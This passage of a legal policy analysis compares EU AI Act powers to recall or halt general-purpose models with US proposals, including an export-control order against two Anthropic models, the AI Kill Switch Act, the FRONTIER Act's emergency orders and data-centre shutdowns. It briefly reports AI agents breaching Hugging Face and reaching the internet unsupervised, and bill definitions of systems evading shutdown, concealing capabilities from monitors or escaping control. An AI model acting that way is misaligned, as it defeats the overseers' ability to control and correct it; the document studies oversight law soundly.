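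The definition of recall partly answers this point, because it covers any measure "aiming to" return the product or disable its use. A provider could therefore comply with a recall by removing its files, telling known users to stop and ending its support, even though many copies would still be running.

### One fine and no daily penalty

In the European Commission's official text of Article 101, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million applies to all four grounds for a fine, including refusal to withdraw a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access for an evaluation, but the official text has no lower tier.

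A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for each day, or other period, in which it fails to comply. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when it fixes "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation sets time limits for imposing and enforcing such payments. Neither text has a rule on when the Commission may impose them, at what rate or by what procedure.

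Uuk pointed out in April 2026 that the AI Act has no express provisions on periodic penalties, unlike the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (a law on the largest digital platforms). He argued that a single fine may not be enough to make a company comply promptly while it is still breaking the rules. He asked the Commission to fill the gap in the implementing regulation.

The final regulation repeats the references but does not fill the gap. The Commission probably could not have done so, because Article 101 authorises it to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Court of Justice has long held that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and a passing reference in a sentence about the size of fines is unlikely to meet that test.

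The legislators could have added the missing rules that summer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, dates from 8 July, 12 days before the Commission adopted the implementing regulation. It created daily penalties, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under Article 75c, the Office can use these penalties, which can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover, to enforce an order to correct a system.

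The Commission therefore almost certainly cannot impose daily penalties on a provider for refusing to withdraw a model, although it can impose them over some of the provider's own products. For example, the AI Office could impose a daily penalty if OpenAI ignored an order about ChatGPT, but the Commission could only fine OpenAI for ignoring a request to withdraw GPT-5.

A daily penalty and a fine can add up to similar totals. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €2.7 million. At that rate, the penalty would take about 219 days to reach €600 million, the maximum fine for a company of that size. The important difference is the incentive to comply. A daily penalty grows until the company complies, while a company that has already paid a fine may see little reason to change course.

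The Commission could respond by requesting the withdrawal again and fining the second refusal. It could also impose a higher fine for a long refusal, since Article 101 requires it to consider the duration of the infringement. Each new fine would need new preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the provider to reply. The provider might also claim that the Commission was punishing it twice for the same conduct.

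Acting against the provider's own products may work better, at least when the company sells both models and products built on them. OpenAI would lose much of its direct business with the public if the AI Office issued an order against ChatGPT. But the order would not affect companies that use GPT-5 through the API, and the AI Office would have to show that ChatGPT itself broke the rules for AI systems.

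### Stopping a model in an emergency

The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Its Article 5(3) allows the Commission to "order interim measures", urgent temporary orders that precede a full investigation, against a model provider. The examples in the text include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission may issue such an order only if:

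- it has not yet opened proceedings for a fine;
- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements or another public interest that the Act covers;
- it has made a prima facie finding that the provider infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

Suppose hospitals in three countries reported that a new model, acting as an agent, had broken into their networks, and the provider had told the AI Office nothing. The attacks would be evidence of a risk to health, and the provider's silence evidence that it had breached its duty to report serious incidents. While investigating, the Commission could order the provider to stop supplying the model in the EU.

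The danger alone would not be enough to justify the order. If the provider had reported the attacks at once and done everything else the Act requires, the Commission would have no apparent infringement on which to base it. The Commission would have to use Article 93, which does not require an apparent infringement for a withdrawal.

The language versions also differ on how serious the risk must be. In the English text, "serious damage" seems to apply to everything listed after it. In the German text, "serious" applies only to damage to health, and safety requirements and other public interests are separate grounds. The German version also lists preventing supply as a reason for acting, while the English version gives it as an example of a measure. All language versions of EU law have equal authority, so a court would have to settle the threshold by considering the rule's purpose.

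### Whether the Commission could create this power

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which cover arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither provision mentions interim measures, nor do the regulation's six explanatory recitals.

CCIA Europe argued that Article 5(3) exceeds the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation, which in its view grant such powers only for AI systems. An implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements, so the association asked the Commission to delete the provision.

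This objection rests on a well-established principle. Under the EU treaties, an implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law. The Court of Justice allows the Commission to add detail in such an act, but not to supplement or amend the law itself. Ordering a product off the market before any finding of wrongdoing looks more like a new power than a procedural detail.

The Commission's position is harder to defend because Article 101(6) concerns arrangements for proceedings, while Article 5(3) applies only before the Commission opens any. The other legal basis, Article 92, would also be weaker if BSA is right to call it "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". BSA was objecting that testers might change how a live model behaves, and did not comment on interim measures.

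Other EU laws do not have this problem, because the main law itself grants the power. In competition law, the Council of member state governments included it in Regulation 1/2003, the main enforcement regulation. The legislators included similar powers in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

| Law | Where the power appears | Risk required | When the Commission may act | Time limit |
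|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Regulation 1/2003, Article 8 | Serious and irreparable damage to competition | No stage specified | Fixed period, renewable |
| Digital Services Act | Article 70 | Serious damage to users of the service | During proceedings | Fixed period, renewable |
| Digital Markets Act | Article 24 | Serious and irreparable damage to business or end users | During proceedings | Fixed period, renewable |
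| AI Act (models) | Implementing regulation, Article 5(3) | Serious damage to health, safety requirements or other public interests | Before proceedings | None stated |

The wording of Article 5(3) closely follows these laws, including the phrase "prima facie finding" of an infringement. The Commission seems to have copied a familiar power into a law that did not contain it, and left out the time limit.

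The Commission's best argument also comes from competition law. The first enforcement regulation, from 1962, did not mention interim measures. In 1980, the Court of Justice nevertheless held in *Camera Care* that the Commission could order them, because without them it could not effectively exercise its power to end infringements. The Commission could likewise argue that the AI Act's power to have a model withdrawn would achieve little if the harm happened before the investigation ended.

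In *Camera Care*, the Court required the measures to be urgent and temporary, and required the Commission to respect essential safeguards, including the company's right to be heard. The 1962 regulation also gave the Commission an express power to order companies to end infringements, which is firmer than a power to request. The case helps the Commission mainly if its order has a fixed end date and the provider has a chance to respond.

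The Commission could instead present Article 5(3) as a way of using Article 93 urgently. Article 5(2) of the regulation allows it to use its powers over model providers before it opens proceedings, and a recital mentions requesting measures at that stage. An interim order would then be based on text the legislators wrote, and ignoring it would lead to a fine under Article 101.

Treating an interim order as only a request under Article 93 would make the word "order" redundant. It would also be odd for the Commission to need urgency, serious damage and an apparent infringement for a temporary stop, when Article 93 lets it request a permanent one without any of them.

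Uuk defended the power on policy grounds, arguing that it reflects the precautionary principle, which allows EU authorities to act against a serious risk before they have full scientific proof. He called it indispensable to credible product safety law, because failures in one model can spread quickly to the companies and users that depend on it. These are good reasons to grant the power, but they do not show that the legislators granted it.

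### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, described the interim measures without questioning their legal basis. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, warned that suspending a model could disrupt advertising campaigns that depend on it.

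Several other provisions changed between March and July. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final text gives them at least 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. The Commission removed a phrase allowing it to reopen closed cases "at any time", but kept an open-ended list of reasons for reopening them. Providers gained the right to comment on the experts who test their models, as CCIA Europe wanted. Uuk wanted experts to declare their interests, and they must now do so.

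Article 5(3) barely changed between the draft and the final text. The draft wording in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* has the same grounds and the same example of keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe had asked for the provision to be deleted and Uuk had asked for it to be extended, but the Commission did neither.

Uuk had asked for the text to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market, and to let the Commission use them after opening proceedings as well as before. He called limiting them to the period before proceedings "an arbitrary constraint" that could leave the public exposed during a long investigation.

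The limit remains, so the Commission loses the power at the point where the other laws grant it. If a new danger appeared during a fine case, the provider could argue that Article 5(3) no longer applied. Uuk's change would also have helped with the legal basis, since an interim order made during proceedings is easier to describe as an arrangement for those proceedings.

Before the Commission adopted the regulation, a committee of member state representatives gave an opinion on it, and the Commission states that the measures are in line with that opinion. This suggests that national governments had no strong objection to the emergency power. But the opinion does not settle the legal question, because the committee cannot enlarge the powers that the Parliament and the Council gave the Commission in the Act.

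### What a provider could do about an interim order

CCIA Europe's second complaint was that Article 5(3) does not give the provider a right to be heard. If the provision stayed, the association wanted the Commission to add the procedural rights from the market surveillance regulation and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, but the final text does neither.

The missing procedural rights matter more after an urgent order than before it, because the market surveillance rules that Article 94 extends to model providers let an authority skip the prior hearing in urgent cases. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The Charter separately guarantees a hearing before any individual measure that would harm the person concerned. The Commission would be unwise to treat the absence of a hearing requirement in Article 5(3) as permission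 to refuse a hearing altogether.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring the order. Competition law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act all allow fines for breaching an interim measure, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not list interim measures as a ground for a fine. It covers measures "requested under Article 93", which include an order under Article 5(3) only if the Commission is right that Article 5(3) is a way of using Article 93. Otherwise, the Commission could fine the provider only for the original infringement, such as the failure to report the attacks on hospitals.

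A provider could challenge the interim order in the EU courts and argue in the same case that Article 5(3) is unlawful. If the court agreed, it would annul the order, but Article 93 would remain because the legislators wrote it into the Act. In an emergency, the Commission's safest course would be to issue the order and request a restriction or withdrawal under Article 93 at the same time. A provider that ignored both would risk a fine for ignoring the request, even if the court later annulled the order.

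## The American case for ordering the developer to stop

The US government has already ordered a developer to restrict access to its models, which the European Commission may only be able to request. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June. The United States has no federal law on recalling AI models, so the department relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote to control the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad.

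Several members of Congress and Anthropic think the government should be able to order a named company to stop supplying a model, but not in the way it did in June. Some of them would also let officials order a company to stop using or developing a model. They want Congress to decide in advance what officials must show and how a company can respond. Two bills in the House of Representatives would do this, and the June order is the only real case to compare them with.

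### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday. It required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the order restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government has not published the order, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic.

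The directive did not call for a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It did not explain why, but online services usually record a customer's email address and payment card, not their citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

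A restriction on one group of users therefore became a withdrawal for everyone, including Anthropic's customers in Europe, who lost the two models seven weeks before the Commission's own power to restrict models began. The same could happen under Article 93 of the AI Act. If the Commission asked a provider to limit a model to vetted users, a provider with no vetting system would have to cut off every EU customer until it had built one.

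According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique, which consisted largely of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that security teams use those models for this work every day.

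### The export-control power

The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of national security law. The analysis inferred this from press reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department notify a company privately in writing that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction.

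Exporters call these documents "is-informed" letters. The department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to require a licence for sales to particular customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and applied to models that had not been under export controls. Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

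If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the known facts fit it poorly, because a technique for finding minor software flaws is far from being a weapon of mass destruction. The department may have had stronger evidence, but it has published none. A company would also be in a weak position to contest such a letter, because the 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the general statute under which US courts review federal agencies.

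Just Security's main complaint was secrecy. The government published neither the order nor the reason for it, and did not explain why it had chosen Anthropic over other developers with comparable models. Just Security reported, without endorsing it, some observers' suspicion that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* traces that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by describing the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models were to share the problem.

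The secrecy may be hard to avoid under present law. The Trump administration had opposed heavy controls on American models, and in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule restricting AI exports. Just Security concluded that unless the government accepts broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have no tool except one-off private directives. An official who believed a model was dangerous would then have to use a law written for a different problem, without the published standards that a safety law would normally contain.

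### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to the standard behind it. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so applying the standard to all developers would in effect stop all new releases.

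The company also defended its precautions. Before release, it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the rest by monitoring. It kept customer data for 30 days for this monitoring.

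This account comes from an interested party, and the government has not published its own. The sponsors of one of the House bills considered the episode much more serious, saying that the two models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department had to act. The order ended after 18 days, but that does not show which view is right, because officials might have concluded either that they had overreacted or that Anthropic had fixed a real problem.

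Anthropic had just lost two products to a government order, but it did not object to the power itself. It said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. This concession covers only the release of models, while the more ambitious of the two House bills would also reach training and a company's use of its own models.

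### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. In their press release (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026), they said the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law". They also cited a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. The bill's text is dated 13 July, so the breach strengthened the case for an existing proposal.

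The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to build the means to stop a model and would let the government order them to use it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise both powers through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

A company falls under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one;
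- it offers that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered system is one developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Secretary would have to review both definitions every year, considering the burden on small businesses and how companies distribute a model's weights. The bill excludes personal, academic and non-commercial use.

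Lieu's office says the duties apply to "developers", but the text also covers operators. A company that built a popular product on GPT-5 and earned $500 million from it would have to be able to shut that product down, even though OpenAI made the model. The small firm with a legal research tool would not be covered because its revenue is too low, and neither would a well-funded laboratory that had trained a very powerful model but sold nothing.

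Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference, that is, stop the model from answering requests;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing a model down, cutting its computing power or disabling one capability. A company might also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which would help hospitals or power companies that rely on it. When writing the rules, the Secretary must weigh the risk that such measures would disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days.

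The power to give orders depends on a "covered incident". Homeland Security must determine, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of the following has already happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people died or the economic damage reached $100 million;
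- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escaped control.

Only the second item on this list requires any harm. The definition of lost control is also broad, covering any case where a system pursues a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, it could include an AI agent that deleted a customer's files while trying to tidy a folder. The main limit is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A court would probably use that phrase to strike down a full shutdown over deleted files, but by then the company might have been offline for weeks.

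Once it receives an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and usage records, warn operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Homeland Security then checks compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The Secretary must report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. It also does not set an end date for an order or require the Secretary to lift one when the danger has passed.

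The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the text does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day, in each case after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $600 million, about as much as the largest single fine the Commission could impose on a provider with a turnover of €20 billion. The American penalty would keep growing for as long as the company ignored the order.

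### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) the same day, with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Most of the bill concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders. This power goes further than anything in the Kill Switch bill or the AI Act's rules on models.

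Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Unlike the Kill Switch bill, Section 8 sets no minimum revenue, so an order could apply to a laboratory that had never sold anything.

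The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The bill also limits how the harm must come about. The model must do one of these things:

- give help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
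- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Section 8 sets a higher threshold of harm than the Kill Switch bill but, unlike that bill, would let officials act on a forecast, before any harm or incident has occurred. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, this could decide whether an order comes in time. However, the company and the government would then be arguing about probabilities, which are much harder to prove or disprove than an incident.

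An order can apply only to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or last only as long as a particular safeguard is missing. For instance, the Secretary could bar a company from letting a model run unsupervised on the company's network until outside testers had checked the controls. At the extreme, the Secretary could use the same power to suspend a whole training run.

It is unclear whether the bill covers a model still in training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold and has already entered commerce through supply or use, so a company in the middle of its first large training run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. But the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, and the sponsors evidently meant to cover unfinished work. That definition also mistakenly refers to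 a "subsection (l)" in a list that uses numbers. A court would presumably read it as the twelfth item, where the threshold appears.

Under Section 8, an order also binds the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with the company in the suspended activity. A cloud provider that knowingly kept reselling a suspended model with the developer's cooperation could break the order, whereas the Commission can address an Article 93 request only to the model's provider. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model. The order would probably not cover people unconnected to the company who had already downloaded the weights and were running the model independently, so open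 models present much the same difficulty as they do for an EU recall.

### How long an order would last

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a finished technical assessment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. If the Secretary decides there is no time for that, the Secretary must provide written reasons with the order, and the company promptly gets a chance to fix the problem afterward.

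| Days after service | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the company to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide an application made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, if it has not ended earlier |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless renewed |

Applying early can shorten the provisional order. If the company applied on the first day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the provisional order would lapse on day 38, a week after the decision. The Secretary would have to issue any final order before then, because a final order requires a provisional one still in force. A second provisional order over the same activity needs materially different facts.

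A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. If the Commerce Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must apply them and attach the result. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the company meets the order's conditions or the risk is no longer imminent, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days.

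The sponsors also tried to limit secrecy. Congress receives every order within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders and renewals, and must explain any redactions made to protect matters such as trade secrets and security. The Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders. At the hearing, the company sees all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses.

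No court can review or suspend a provisional order until a final order exists, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case as fast as possible. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. If a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the company has no ordinary way to challenge it in court.

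Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, such as an executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running, would face up to 10 years in prison. The Attorney General could also obtain a court injunction without showing the irreparable harm that US courts normally require.

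Private auditors could start the process. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the auditor judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary would not have to act on the referral.

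### What the bills would have changed in June

Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems of the Anthropic episode. The bill would have given the government a clearer procedure, but on the known facts it would probably not have authorised the Commerce Department's order. The department acted after someone found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody has reported deaths or large losses, and the model did not evade monitoring or resist a shutdown. Homeland Security could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which would fit the bill's broad definition of lost control. Under that reading, almost every jailbreak would be a ground for an order, which is the outcome Anthropic complained about in June.

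Section 8 would have been harder for the government to satisfy. The Secretary would have needed evidence of a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and Anthropic could have replied that the help Fable 5 gave was publicly available from GPT-5.5. The bill's separate exclusion for publicly accessible information counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so GPT-5.5 would not qualify. Anthropic would have had to rely on the narrower phrase about weapons assistance.

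The bill also tries to stop officials from bypassing it. Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any order that ignored it. These rules would apply only if the government cited that risk or a court found that it was a substantial part of the reason. Officials who cited only "national security" in an export-control letter, without details, could deny that Section 8 applied.

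The June order lasted 18 days. Under Section 8, a company in Anthropic's position could have had a hearing at the Commerce Department, but if the Secretary had withdrawn the provisional order on the eighteenth day, no court would have reviewed it on ordinary grounds. The Kill Switch bill gives companies earlier access to a court but requires much less justification from the government. A better law would combine Section 8's finding and time limits with the Kill Switch bill's quick route to a judge.

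### Supporters and critics

Several groups that campaign for stricter AI rules back the Kill Switch bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. His argument supports building an off switch, which a company might do for its own reasons, more than it supports giving an official the power to use it.

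The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the question was about the capability, and its supporters may still disagree about which official should decide to use it and on what evidence.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced separate bills in September that would ban superintelligence without any order to a particular company. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), Casar's version would stop the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would apply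 to every covered developer and require no finding about any one model.

Opponents of strict controls warn that slowing American developers could weaken the country's competitiveness. The administration takes a similar view of regulation in general, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for releasing new models. An emergency order differs from a licence because it comes only after a finding of danger, so a company can still release a model without prior approval. The June directive shows that the administration is willing to stop a model when it sees a security threat, so it may object more to accepting fixed rules than to halting a model.

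The sharpest criticism of the FRONTIER Act has concerned matters outside Section 8. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group's president, Brad Carson, had endorsed the Kill Switch bill, which leaves state AI laws in place. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. An advocate who backed the bill for its emergency orders would also have had to accept weaker state protection.

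### After the November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. By 1 December they held at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump can still veto legislation, and the Democrats on their own lack the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), counted mandatory kill switches among the ideas with bipartisan support but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

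In late November, the Kill Switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants the outgoing Congress to pass it before 3 January. If that fails, he will be better placed to revive it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, on 18 November. Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, which Lau and colleagues say already has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

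The alliance behind the FRONTIER Act is less secure. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version, with the full text to follow. The rewrite would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that it also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

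Obernolte told reporters that Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The bill described in the report would establish a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year. No section of the FRONTIER Act as introduced does that, so he may have meant another proposal. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced.

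## The American case for stopping the computing facility

Under both House bills, a halt would apply to the company that makes or sells a model. Supporters of other American proposals want the law to act through the data centre's operator. Developers often train and run large models in data centres that belong to someone else, and the operator can stop the work by cutting the electricity, the network connection or the customer's account.

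### Why the machines

Large AI sites are hard to hide, whereas a finished model is a set of files that fits on a few disks. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) mentions a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity in a year as New Orleans. A site on that scale needs a grid connection, building permits and a very large order of chips, all of which leave records that officials can check.

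A 20-megawatt site, the size S. 4214 mentions, could hold roughly 14,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Each chip can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers normally use for training. At a third of that speed, the site would complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold, in about 24 days, and one of 10^26 FLOP, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in about eight months. A developer that wants results sooner needs a much larger site, which few companies can afford.

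The operator of a site can act without the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. An order to the cloud company would work even if the developer refused to comply, went to court or had lost control of its software. The argument is weaker for Google, which trains its models in its own data centres and so is both operator and developer. The electricity supplier might then be the only outsider able to stop the work, and a site with its own generators could keep running without the grid.

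Shutting down the computing facility also halts work that no customer sees, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run agents that write the developer's own code. Representative Greg Casar wants to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, his press release as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate. A company would probably use that ability internally before it sold anything, so a rule about sales could come too late.

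Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can resume a stopped run from the last copy, at the same site or elsewhere. A mistaken order would therefore delay the developer but destroy little finished work. It also means that an order halts the run only until the developer finds another facility.

Shutting down a facility in time also depends on someone noticing the problem. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet on their own in July. That delay is a reason not to make the developer the only party able to shut its systems down. But a data centre operator normally sees a customer's power use and network traffic, not the messages between the customer's agents,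 and might not have noticed any sooner. *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft law from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, paired emergency powers with monitoring of AI hardware.

American bills and drafts would act on computing in four ways:

| Rule | Example | Who must act | Effect on a site already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on building | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442), pending | Anyone building or upgrading a site | It keeps running but cannot upgrade |
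| Pause on large training runs | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538), pending | The developer | Runs above the threshold stop, and other work continues |
| Duty to be able to cut off a customer | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The operator | None until the operator uses the ability |
| Official power to stop a site | Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | The operator, on an official's order | Work stops |

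### A freeze on building

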